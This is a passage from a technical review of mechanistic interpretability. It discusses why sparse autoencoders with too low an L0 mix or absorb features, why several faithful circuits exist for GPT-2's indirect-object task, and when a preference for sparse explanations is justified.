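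$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-2\,P(A)\,\mathbb E\big[m_i m_j\mid A\big].$$

Both strengths are positive, so the error falls. The tilt does harm on other inputs, but that harm grows with $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it.

The formula contains only probabilities and expected values. More data will make estimates of these more accurate but won't change the formula's sign, so the method is statistically inconsistent. To be "positively misleading" in Felsenstein's sense, training would also have to converge on one particular wrong dictionary, which the theorem does not show.

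The proofs assume that features add linearly and lie at right angles, that the encoder and decoder share weights, and that there are no bias terms. The last assumption matters because the second theorem, taken literally, predicts positive mixing whenever features occur together. In the simulations, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated features mixed negatively.

The likely explanation is the trained SAEs' bias, a constant vector added to every reconstruction. The bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents only have to capture departures from that average, and these departures depend on the correlations. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) observed something like this in *Feature Hedging*, using two independent features and a single latent. The latent learned the first feature correctly, and the bias learned the second at a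 strength of 0.2, the share of inputs on which it occurred.

Correlated features are hard to avoid in language. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that correlations in language-model activity violate the irrepresentable condition, which the lasso needs to select the right variables. Linearity is less certain, since some features of language models may not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard linear features as the favourable case, because SAEs are designed for them and still fail. But if a model's features are not directions, its true L0 is also unclear.

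### Plots that reject the correct SAE

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting sparsity against reconstruction error, which can hide this problem. In the 50-feature simulation, the trained SAEs had lower reconstruction error than the hand-built one at every plotted L0 below 11. A researcher relying on that plot would reject the correct, hand-built SAE, much as someone using parsimony would reject the true tree in Felsenstein's example.

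Starting with too low an L0 can also leave an SAE with wrong latents even after L0 is raised. The team trained one SAE with an L0 that rose from 2 to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. Many of its latents were still wrong at the end. Another SAE, whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 on the same schedule, learned the correct features. The wrong latents seem to be a local minimum that training has difficulty leaving.

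A penalty may be safer than a fixed limit. With JumpReLU SAEs, a wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 close to the true value. The team attributes this to the particular training recipe, which came from Anthropic.

### Checking L0 without an answer key

In a real model, one cannot compare latents with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for signs of mixing within the dictionary. If the dictionary has $h$ latents with directions $w_1,\dots,w_h$, their diagnostic is the average similarity between pairs of directions:

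$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{\binom h2}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(w_i,w_j)\big| .$$

Latents for separate features should be nearly at right angles, so the cosines between them should be close to zero. If the same outside feature leaks into latents $i$ and $j$ with weights $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their cosine becomes $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. In the 50-feature simulation, the average cosine was lowest at the true L0.

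The team then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from only a few latents.

Most of the public SAEs that the team checked on Neuronpedia, an online library, had an L0 below 100. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the diagnostic suggested an L0 of 200–250. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

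This conclusion is plausible but extrapolates from a few layers of two small models. The right L0 also depends on dictionary size. When the team gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so the diagnostic is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. There may be no single best L0, since 750 appeared too high for some of Gemma's latents and too low for others.

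The match with sparse probing is helpful evidence, but weaker than a comparison with known features would be. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that dictionaries of random features can match trained SAEs on sparse probing.

### When one latent absorbs another

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a dictionary that reconstructs everything perfectly but contains the wrong features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes how this can happen when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child. A correct dictionary needs two active latents for "short", one for each feature. An SAE can reduce this to one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and switching off the general "starts with S"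 latent for that word. The researchers call this feature absorption.

The table uses the frequencies from the team's simulation, in which the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, correct dictionary | Active latents, after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Another word starting with S | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Any other word | 75% | 0 | 0 |
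| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the choice between them depends only on sparsity. The usual penalty on the size of the activations also favours absorption. If both features have strength 1 and lie at right angles, the two separate latents have a total activation of 2 on "short", while the combined latent has an activation of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. The simulated SAE learned the absorbed version from 100 million examples. When the features were independent instead, the SAE learned the correct version.

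The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2b. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and removing it made the model much less able to name the word's first letter. Removing the latent did not have this effect if its "starts with S" component had already been taken out, so the model had been using that component.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in sparser and larger dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases in which the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly activates in its place. Someone monitoring a model can therefore mistake a latent for a reliable detector of some behaviour when it misses particular instances.

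Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe another way sparsity can favour the simpler signal. Suppose reasoning text contains a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", along with a more complex pattern that varies across many directions. The sparsity penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent's activation. The strong cue remains, but the complex pattern mostly disappears because each of its components is weak. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty, the share of the pattern that remains shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. This happens on each input separately, even with a perfect dictionary, so more training data would not prevent it.

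The theory is deliberately simplified, and the team uses it mainly to motivate experiments. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, they chose the latents that best separated reasoning from other text. Between 45% and 90% of these became active when the team inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. None of the remaining latents passed further tests with paraphrases and counterexamples. Sparsity may not be the only cause, because choosing latents by how well they separate two kinds of text also favors simple cues.

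### When a stronger penalty helps

Feature hedging has a different cause. The dictionary has too few latents for every feature to have its own, so training to reduce reconstruction error pushes the existing latents to include parts of the missing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the mixing at low L0 a version of hedging in which too few latents are active, rather than too few being in the dictionary.

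The simplest case has two features and one latent, which should represent only the first feature. Chanin and colleagues varied how the features were related and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

| How the features are related | What the latent learns | Does a stronger penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| The second occurs only with the first | The first plus some of the second | No |
| Positively correlated, but each can occur alone | The first plus some of the second | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
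| Negatively correlated | The first minus some of the second | No |

In the middle row, mixing in the second feature makes the latent fire on inputs where only that feature is present. The sparsity penalty discourages these extra activations, and strengthening it corrected the error. The latent was mixed with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and matched the first feature exactly with 0.1. In the other two rows, mixing does not make the latent fire more often, so the penalty does not discourage it.

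A larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely. The team added 64 latents to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and measured how far the old latents shifted along the new directions, as a sign of what they had been hedging. Hedging fell steeply as dictionaries grew from 128 latents to 65,536 but never reached zero.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined these problems in a larger simulation with 16,384 known features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies. They gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models are probably also too small. The true L0 was 34, and they trained SAEs with L0s from 15 to 45. The best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 measures how well each latent detects its closest feature and 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activity did contain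 the information needed to detect the features more accurately.

The matching pursuit design had the lowest reconstruction error but some of the worst latents. When the team squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved while its latents became less accurate. Choosing a better L0 would therefore not be enough to make an SAE's latents correct. The size of these errors in a language model is uncertain, because the simulation's correlations and hierarchies are guesses about what real features are like.

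### Do separate SAEs agree?

Researchers can test SAEs without knowing the correct features by training several on the same data from different random starting weights and comparing their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a latent as shared if its best match in another SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. For smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE did not appear in any of the others, although many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret.

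More recently, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in a smaller setting. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half appeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. The unstable latents mostly responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

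Together, the unstable latents covered nearly the same part of the activity space in every run, even though their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. Similarly, many different pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial features that shared a two-dimensional space. The SAEs found the space but not the individual features. This is non-identifiability rather than a preference for one wrong description. The team does not claim that non-identifiability explains every unstable latent.

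As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features. Two matching latents may also have different effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether removing either latent in a matched pair changes the model's output in the same way. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed this test in later layers.

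Comparing SAEs from different training runs can expose some spurious latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across runs, even though automatically generated explanations of the latents could still score well.

Agreement between SAEs is harder to interpret, because SAEs trained on the same objective can make the same errors. In the GPT-2 experiments, lowering the number of active latents (L0) from 80 to 32 raised the share of stable latents from 50% to 62%. The right L0 for that layer is unknown, but in the simulations in *Sparse but Wrong*, setting L0 too low made every latent wrong. A researcher who chose the SAE with the most reproducible latents could therefore choose one that is too sparse.

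## Does the smallest faithful circuit show how the model works?

The smallest faithful circuit does not reliably show how the model works. Researchers can often find many circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, and the smallest one known for the indirect-object task probably reaches its answers differently from the model. Most of the published evidence shows only that circuits are not unique. Showing that a circuit is wrong is harder, because researchers need some independent knowledge of the model to check it against.

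### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the most thorough count, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. The paper tested every possible circuit by itself, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that got every answer right. For each one, it listed all the ways of reading the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with their activity. There were about 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

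The team also started with two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for them in the network. One checks that at least one input is true but not both, and the other checks whether only the first is true or only the second is. The team counted a match only if changing an intermediate step had the same effect on the output in the algorithm and in the network. Both algorithms matched, and the team found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the neurons.

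The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the disagreement, since it can include both a circuit and a larger one that contains it. The two algorithms conflict more clearly because they compute different intermediate results.

When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components. No network had just one interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, so networks that learn more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so it is hard to know how far these counts apply to them. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last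 few layers alone.

Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. The team also doubts that one extra node is enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They mainly study standalone circuits, which have to do the task with every outside signal set to zero. An existing method, DiscoGP, finds such circuits by gradient descent. It gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$, and the function $\sigma$ turns this into a value between 0 and 1 that acts as a soft decision about keeping the edge. The team ran the method once to get a circuit $R$, then ran it again with an added penalty for reusing the edges of $R$:

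$$\text{loss}=\text{task error}+a\cdot\text{size}+b\cdot\text{leftover ability}+\frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the penalty weights. Leftover ability is how well the model can still do the task without the circuit. The last term, the overlap penalty, pushes the search towards edges that the first circuit did not use.

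On the indirect-object task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. The team calls this close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46 edges. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, so comparing a few ordinary runs would not reveal how different two working circuits can be. On eight other tasks, mostly on English grammar, the paired circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

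The two indirect-object circuits differ more in their wiring than in their components. Each uses roughly 70% of the model's components, and the two sets overlap by 64.2%.

With more runs, the common part shrinks further. Twenty runs with the penalty gave circuits that averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs do not converge on a common core.

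The paper's own results suggest that the circuits have a common core. The circuits from every run share 11 edges, while twenty random circuits of this size would almost never share even one. Those 11 edges alone give the right answer more than 90% of the time, and an appendix to the paper calls them "highly robust or essentially indispensable components". An overlap percentage gives every edge the same weight, so it can be tiny even when the circuits share the edges that matter most.

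The original two circuits also do not behave like independent routes to the answer. When the team removed the first from GPT-2, the second did not make up for it. Accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below chance, although 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but running each one with the rest of the model switched off cannot establish that.

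The paper also offers a theorem to explain why such pairs exist. A model has so many possible circuits that some very different ones must have nearly the same effect on the output. This counting shows that two circuits match each other, but the proof has to assume that both match the full model.

The proof also works only for a limited number of prompts. It counts one edge per attention head and MLP layer, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and about $10^{47}$ possible circuits. If we record one score per prompt and distinguish only ten levels, 47 prompts give about as many possible sets of scores as there are circuits, and the proof no longer guarantees a match. The experiments show that low-overlap circuits exist, but the theorem does not show that they must still match on a large and varied set of prompts.

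### Parts that hide other parts

Different circuits can pass the same test partly because the model contains redundant parts. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, backup heads replaced most of their contribution. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair between whole layers, where removing one attention layer while a model is recalling a fact causes another to contribute more.

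In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary training text and found self-repair across several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes the rest of the model added back more than the head had contributed.

Researchers have identified two mechanisms that can partly offset the removal of an attention head. First, the model rescales its running state to a standard size just before the output, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others. Second, small groups of neurons normally cancel part of what a head writes, and they cancel less when that head is removed.

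*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a further mechanism in heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues had called negative name movers. These heads lower the score of a word that the model is already predicting. If an experimenter removes 10.7, the word reaches layer 11 with a higher score, and 11.10 suppresses it more strongly. Removing the name movers does so little damage partly because the right name then has a lower score, so the negative heads suppress it less. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads, but Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, also show a weaker form of copy suppression. Dropout is therefore not necessary for this kind of self-repair.

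Because of self-repair, components are hard to find by removing them one at a time. Suppose a main head adds 3 points to the right name's score. A backup head adds nothing while the main head is working, but adds 2.8 points if the main head is gone. Removing the backup changes nothing, and removing the main head lowers the score by only 0.2. A method that tests each head separately and ignores effects below 0.5 would miss both, even though removing them together lowers the score by all 3 points.

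ACDC does slightly better because each removal is permanent. It deletes the first head it tests and then has to keep the other. If it tests the backup first, it keeps the main head, which is correct. If it tests the main head first, it keeps the backup, which contributes nothing in the intact model. The resulting circuit is faithful and as small as possible, but it includes the wrong head.

*The Hydra Effect* raises a similar question about whether responsibility lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the parts that compensate once that layer is removed. An auditor who wants to know how the model works now needs to identify the layer, while someone who plans to disable a behaviour also needs to identify the parts that would compensate.

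### How much depends on the settings

ACDC tests the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order and kept the threshold fixed, ACDC returned different circuits. They also repeated edge pruning with different random seeds and two losses. The table gives the results on the indirect-object task.

| Search | Setting | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Accuracy |
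|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, shuffled heads | Replace signals with those from another prompt | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, shuffled heads | Replace signals with zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge pruning, different seeds | Get the task's answer right | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| Edge pruning, different seeds | Match the model's full output distribution | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |

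In the first row, the edges found in every run make up about half of an average circuit. With zero ablation, they make up only 14%, and the circuits are six times as large. So the choice of ablation causes some of the non-uniqueness.

The standalone circuits all use zero ablation, which may be criticized for putting the model in a state it never enters on its own. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but no repeated name.

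The DiscoGP paper reasonably replies that signals from another prompt still carry a good deal of information, such as the fact that a name belongs in a certain position, so a circuit can depend on parts that it supposedly leaves out. Zero ablation shows what some of the model's parts can do alone, while substituting signals from another prompt shows which parts carry the information that differs between the prompts. Zero ablation takes the model further from how it normally runs, which is usually what an auditor wants to know about.

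The choice of loss also affects how much the circuits overlap. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 when edge pruning only had to get the task's answer right, and 0.340 when it had to match the model's full output distribution. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but two random circuits of 499 edges would overlap by only about 0.01. On a Python documentation task, the lowest overlap rose similarly, from 0.109 to 0.344.

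Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. Another possible explanation is that an easier test has more solutions. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average and spreads the rest over other words. A circuit that only has to rank two names can ignore these probabilities, and its margin between the names can be quite different from the model's. Requiring a circuit to match the full distribution rules out many such circuits. This stricter loss reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because two circuits that share only a third of their edges are still quite different.

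Attribution patching is also sensitive to details that should not matter. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, from John and Mary to Alice and Bob, for instance, the method chose different edges. The circuits overlapped less as the team let the method keep more edges. They also performed poorly on the task, so the instability may come largely from the method's rough scores rather than from redundancy in GPT-2.

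Many researchers test a finished circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, instead of only the edges that the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this lenient test can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. In such cases, most of the apparent faithfulness comes from edges outside the circuit, so a low edge count means little because the test included many more edges.

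### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues also searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest set that could still do the indirect-object task. They found a standalone circuit of three edges:

1. from the model's input to the first MLP layer;
2. from that layer to the value input of head 10.7;
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

With everything else in the model set to zero, this circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. It is the clearest test of parsimony on this task because it is about as small as a circuit can be and other researchers have studied its only attention head, 10.7, in detail. In the intact model, head 10.7 attends to the right name and lowers that name's score. The circuit gets right answers from this head alone, so it must be using the head in a different way.

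The missing inputs suggest how. A head's query and key determine which positions it reads from, and the three-edge circuit supplies neither. If both are constant, every position gets the same attention score, so the head attends equally to all the words so far and suppresses each name in proportion to how often it occurs.

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary occurs once and John twice. Let $s_M$ and $s_J$ be how strongly the head suppresses each name per occurrence. Mary's advantage over John is then proportional to

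$$2s_J-s_M ,$$

which is positive unless the head suppresses "Mary" more than twice as strongly as "John". So the circuit probably finds the right answer by pushing down the name that occurs twice. Differences in strength between names could account for some of its errors.

This explanation is an inference from the wiring, and Chen and colleagues do not test it. An earlier measurement by Wang and colleagues supports part of it. They took the model's state at each name just after the first MLP layer and calculated what the negative name movers would write if they attended only to that name. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five words whose scores fell most, compared with 12% for an average head.

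The rest is also easy to test. On Wang and colleagues' sentences in which both names occur twice, GPT-2 was still right about 77% of the time, but a circuit that only counts occurrences should do little better than guessing.

If the inference is correct, the circuit accurately describes what head 10.7 does to a name it reads but misdescribes how GPT-2 solves the task. In the full model, name movers copy the right name to the output, and head 10.7 counteracts them. The larger standalone circuits may have the same fault, since all 20 contain the three edges and removing those edges lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. However, head 10.7 may receive query and key signals in the larger circuits, which could make it behave more normally.

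Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, leaving everything else in place.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| First only | 99.9% |
| Second only | 99.9% |
| Third only | 99.8% |
| First and second | 31.3% |
| First and third | 31.4% |
| Second and third | 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The results of removing single edges are consistent with GPT-2 not depending on this path. But the three edges form a chain, so removing any one of them breaks the path as completely as removing all three. Removing a second edge must therefore do damage in some other way, which neither the paper nor its appendices explain. The paper describes the lowest figure, 31%, as close to chance, but guessing between two names would give 50%, so the damaged model prefers the wrong name most of the time.

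Self-repair might compensate for one cut and fail after two. All three edges belong to components with other connections. The first MLP layer also reads from the heads in its own layer, and head 10.7 also sends signals to layer 11. But self-repair doesn't easily explain the effect of removing the second and third edges, which changes only head 10.7. Wang and colleagues found that blocking that head's direct effect on the output increases the right name's lead, so removing these edges should do little harm.

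The zeros may have caused this result by disrupting later layers. It may also be an artefact of the evaluation, since three different pairs of cuts gave almost the same result. To check, someone could repeat the cuts, replacing the zeros with signals from another prompt, and report the difference between the two names' scores as well as accuracy.

Chen and colleagues take the circuit as evidence that no component is indispensable. They could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy when they excluded the three edges from the search. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found accurate circuits without those edges.

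But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name mentioned in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit for one half can pick a name by position without detecting that the other name is repeated. The new circuits may solve this simpler task, and the paper does not rule that out. Pooling the prompts is also risky. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average over all the examples without checking whether the model handles them in the same way.

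### When is a circuit wrong?

Two circuits that share few edges may still describe the same mechanism. A circuit is wrong in a stronger sense if it implies something about the full model that an experiment contradicts, for example that a head raises a score when the head actually lowers it.

The best evidence that different circuits can be equally valid comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model is given a list of words, then the start of the same list again, and has to continue it. It deliberately varied only how common the words were. Circuits for different word frequencies overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model. Circuits from repeated runs at the same frequency overlapped only slightly more, by 39% to 80% on average, so the differences between frequencies are weak evidence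 of separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

The team found no sign of separate mechanisms in further tests. Edges that appeared at only one frequency improved performance at the other frequencies almost as much as at their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between frequencies did not disrupt the behaviour. To check that the tests could detect separate mechanisms, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did detect separate mechanisms in those models. The team did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

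These circuits had much more in common than the pairs that Chen and colleagues found. The searches used signals from another prompt and compared full output distributions, the two settings that also gave more agreement in GPT-2. No experiment contradicted the circuits, so the results show only that the circuits are not unique. An auditor could rely on the edges they share, but would be wrong to treat anything found in only one circuit as a fact about the model.

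The XOR networks are also a case of non-uniqueness, since many explanations passed every test and no experiment showed any of them to be false. The low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 are harder to classify. They show that different sets of edges can do the task in isolation, but they would be wrong as explanations if they work only when the rest of the model is switched off. The second circuit failed after the first was removed, which is a reason to suspect this, though the loss of the shared edges could also explain the failure.

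The clearest cases of a faithful circuit giving a wrong explanation come from toy models with redundant parts. We know the mechanism in these models, so we can see when a faithful circuit leaves out half of it or runs through an idle backup. The three-edge circuit is the best candidate for such a case in a real language model. Earlier experiments contradict the idea that head 10.7 supplies the right answer, whatever the reason for the odd results with two cuts.

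Whether a search would choose the three-edge circuit depends on the penalty for size. Suppose the search subtracts 0.02 percentage points of accuracy for each edge. The three-edge circuit scores about 86.6, while an average one of the 929-edge circuits scores about 81. The 11-edge circuit would beat both, with a score of nearly 90 or more. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not change this ranking, just as adding more characters does not correct parsimony's error in Felsenstein's example. Adding sentences in which both names occur twice could change it, because a circuit that only counts names would start to fail.

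## When is a preference for sparse explanations justified?

A preference for sparse explanations makes sense when the mechanism is itself sparse and its parts are not confounded, meaning that nothing else in the model can be mistaken for one of them. The earlier lasso example shows why the second condition matters. The lasso picked up the inert variable $x_3$ because $x_3$'s coefficients on the two relevant variables added up to $\tfrac43$. If they had added up to 0.8, moving a weight of $t$ onto $x_3$ would have reduced the penalty on the other two by $0.8t$ and added $t$ on $x_3$, so the lasso would have left $x_3$ out at every penalty strength. Similarly, setting L0 too low did not make SAE latents mix features in simulations where the features were uncorrelated.

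### What simplicity buys in science

*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), a review of simple models across the sciences, separates two properties that people call parsimony. A model can have few components, such as causes or variables, or it can be inflexible, meaning it fits only a narrow range of possible data. The two often go together, but quantum electrodynamics has many components and still makes extremely precise predictions.

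The risk of overfitting is a reason to limit a search's flexibility, but a flexible search can still produce a circuit with few components. ACDC's circuit for the year task has 68 edges, and there are about $10^{210}$ ways to choose 68 edges from 32,000, so the search had plenty of room to fit quirks of the particular prompts. There is only one way to keep all the edges. Choosing 400 edges would give a search even more room, but a researcher can test for overfitting directly by trying the circuit on new prompts.

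Dubova and colleagues conclude that simplifying a model improves its predictions when the simplifying assumption is right. For example, we can reasonably start by assuming that an untested drug does nothing, because most untested drugs do nothing. But aspirin has known effects on the body, so a model that includes several side effects may predict better than one that includes none. This fits Sober's view that parsimony counts as evidence only under assumptions about the process that produced the data.

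A model that is easy to understand can also misdescribe the world. Dubova and colleagues cite an analysis of LEGO prices in which sets for older children appear more expensive, cheaper or no different, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. They also describe a simulation of scientists who start with a mistaken model and improve it by experiment. Those who chose experiments at random ended up with better models than those who used the mistaken model to choose them. An auditor who tests only the parts in the current circuit could similarly be misled if that circuit is wrong.

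All of this assumes that there is a mechanism to find. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that there is, because a network that handles new inputs well must exploit regularities in its training data, and the steps it takes to do so form an explanation that researchers can extract. The paper calls an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate results closely match the model's at each layer. The lookup table that the cross-layer transcoder learned fails this test, although it passes the usual test of circuit faithfulness, which compares only outputs.

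Their argument gives good reason to expect that a shorter description of the model exists, but not that the description will have few edges. They accept that a model may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics. They only conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

### When the graph with the fewest edges is the true one

Research on causal graphs gives a more exact condition. In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. A missing arrow between two variables implies that they are independent, either outright or once we hold certain other variables fixed. A researcher can discard every graph that implies an independence the data contradict, then choose the remaining graph with the fewest arrows.

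If the researcher has measured all the common causes and every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow, this rule finds the true graph with unlimited data, apart from the direction of some arrows. Causal theorists call the second condition faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit. Garvesh Raskutti and Caroline Uhler proved that faithfulness can be replaced with a weaker condition, that every rival graph compatible with the data has more arrows than the true one.

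Pathways that cancel can violate both conditions. Let $X$, $e$ and $u$ vary independently, and let

$$Y=X+e,\qquad Z=Y-X+u .$$

The true graph has three arrows, X→Y, Y→Z and X→Z. The effects of X on Z along the two routes cancel, which leaves $Z=e+u$, so Z is independent of X. The graph X→Y←Z has only two arrows, and this independence is the only one it implies. The rule therefore selects the two-arrow graph, and the researcher concludes that Z affects Y, when in fact Y affects Z. More data will not correct the error, because X and Z really are independent.

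In a transformer, researchers can avoid this mistake because the order of the layers fixes the direction of every arrow. If X and Y come before Z, a regression of Z on both gives weights of −1 and 1, which restores all three arrows. But this works only because $e$ makes Y vary separately from X. If Y were an exact copy of X, their effects on Z would cancel completely, and the regression would give no reason to keep any arrow into Z. Everything in a network is a fixed function of the prompt, so researchers can't count on a component varying independently.

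Ablation can find the missing arrows only if the researcher cuts one edge at a time. Changing X as a whole also changes Y, and Z stays the same, so a researcher who tests only whole components would conclude that X has no effect on Z.

Defenders of the rule point out that exact cancellation requires a perfect match between weights, which has zero probability if the weights are random, but trained weights are not random. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers counteract the name movers, and Rushing and Nanda found small groups of neurons that cancel part of what a head writes. Because these cancellations are only partial, a statistical test would detect the remaining effect with enough data, but ACDC would still delete an edge whose remaining effect is below its threshold $\tau$, however many prompts the researcher adds.

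### Transformers trained to be sparse

Researchers can also make the sparsity assumption true by building sparsity into the model. In the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues published in November 2025, each neuron has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, the team searched for the smallest group of nodes that could perform it with a loss of 0.15 while every other node stayed frozen at its average activation. A node is a single neuron or channel, which is much smaller than an attention head. The sparse models' circuits were roughly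 16 times smaller than the dense models', and the ratio was similar at other target losses.

Freezing everything else shows that a circuit is sufficient. To check that it was also necessary, the team removed the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running. Performance on the task dropped sharply. A model with a second complete pathway would have kept working, so this result rules out the simplest form of the two-pathway error. The check would not reveal a backup that shares some nodes with the circuit.

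Better evidence comes from a prediction about when the model would fail. One task is to decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges and works in three steps:

1. The model marks each open bracket as it reads it.
2. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every token so far, so it records the average of these marks as the depth of nesting.
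3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold and calls for two brackets if the average is high enough.

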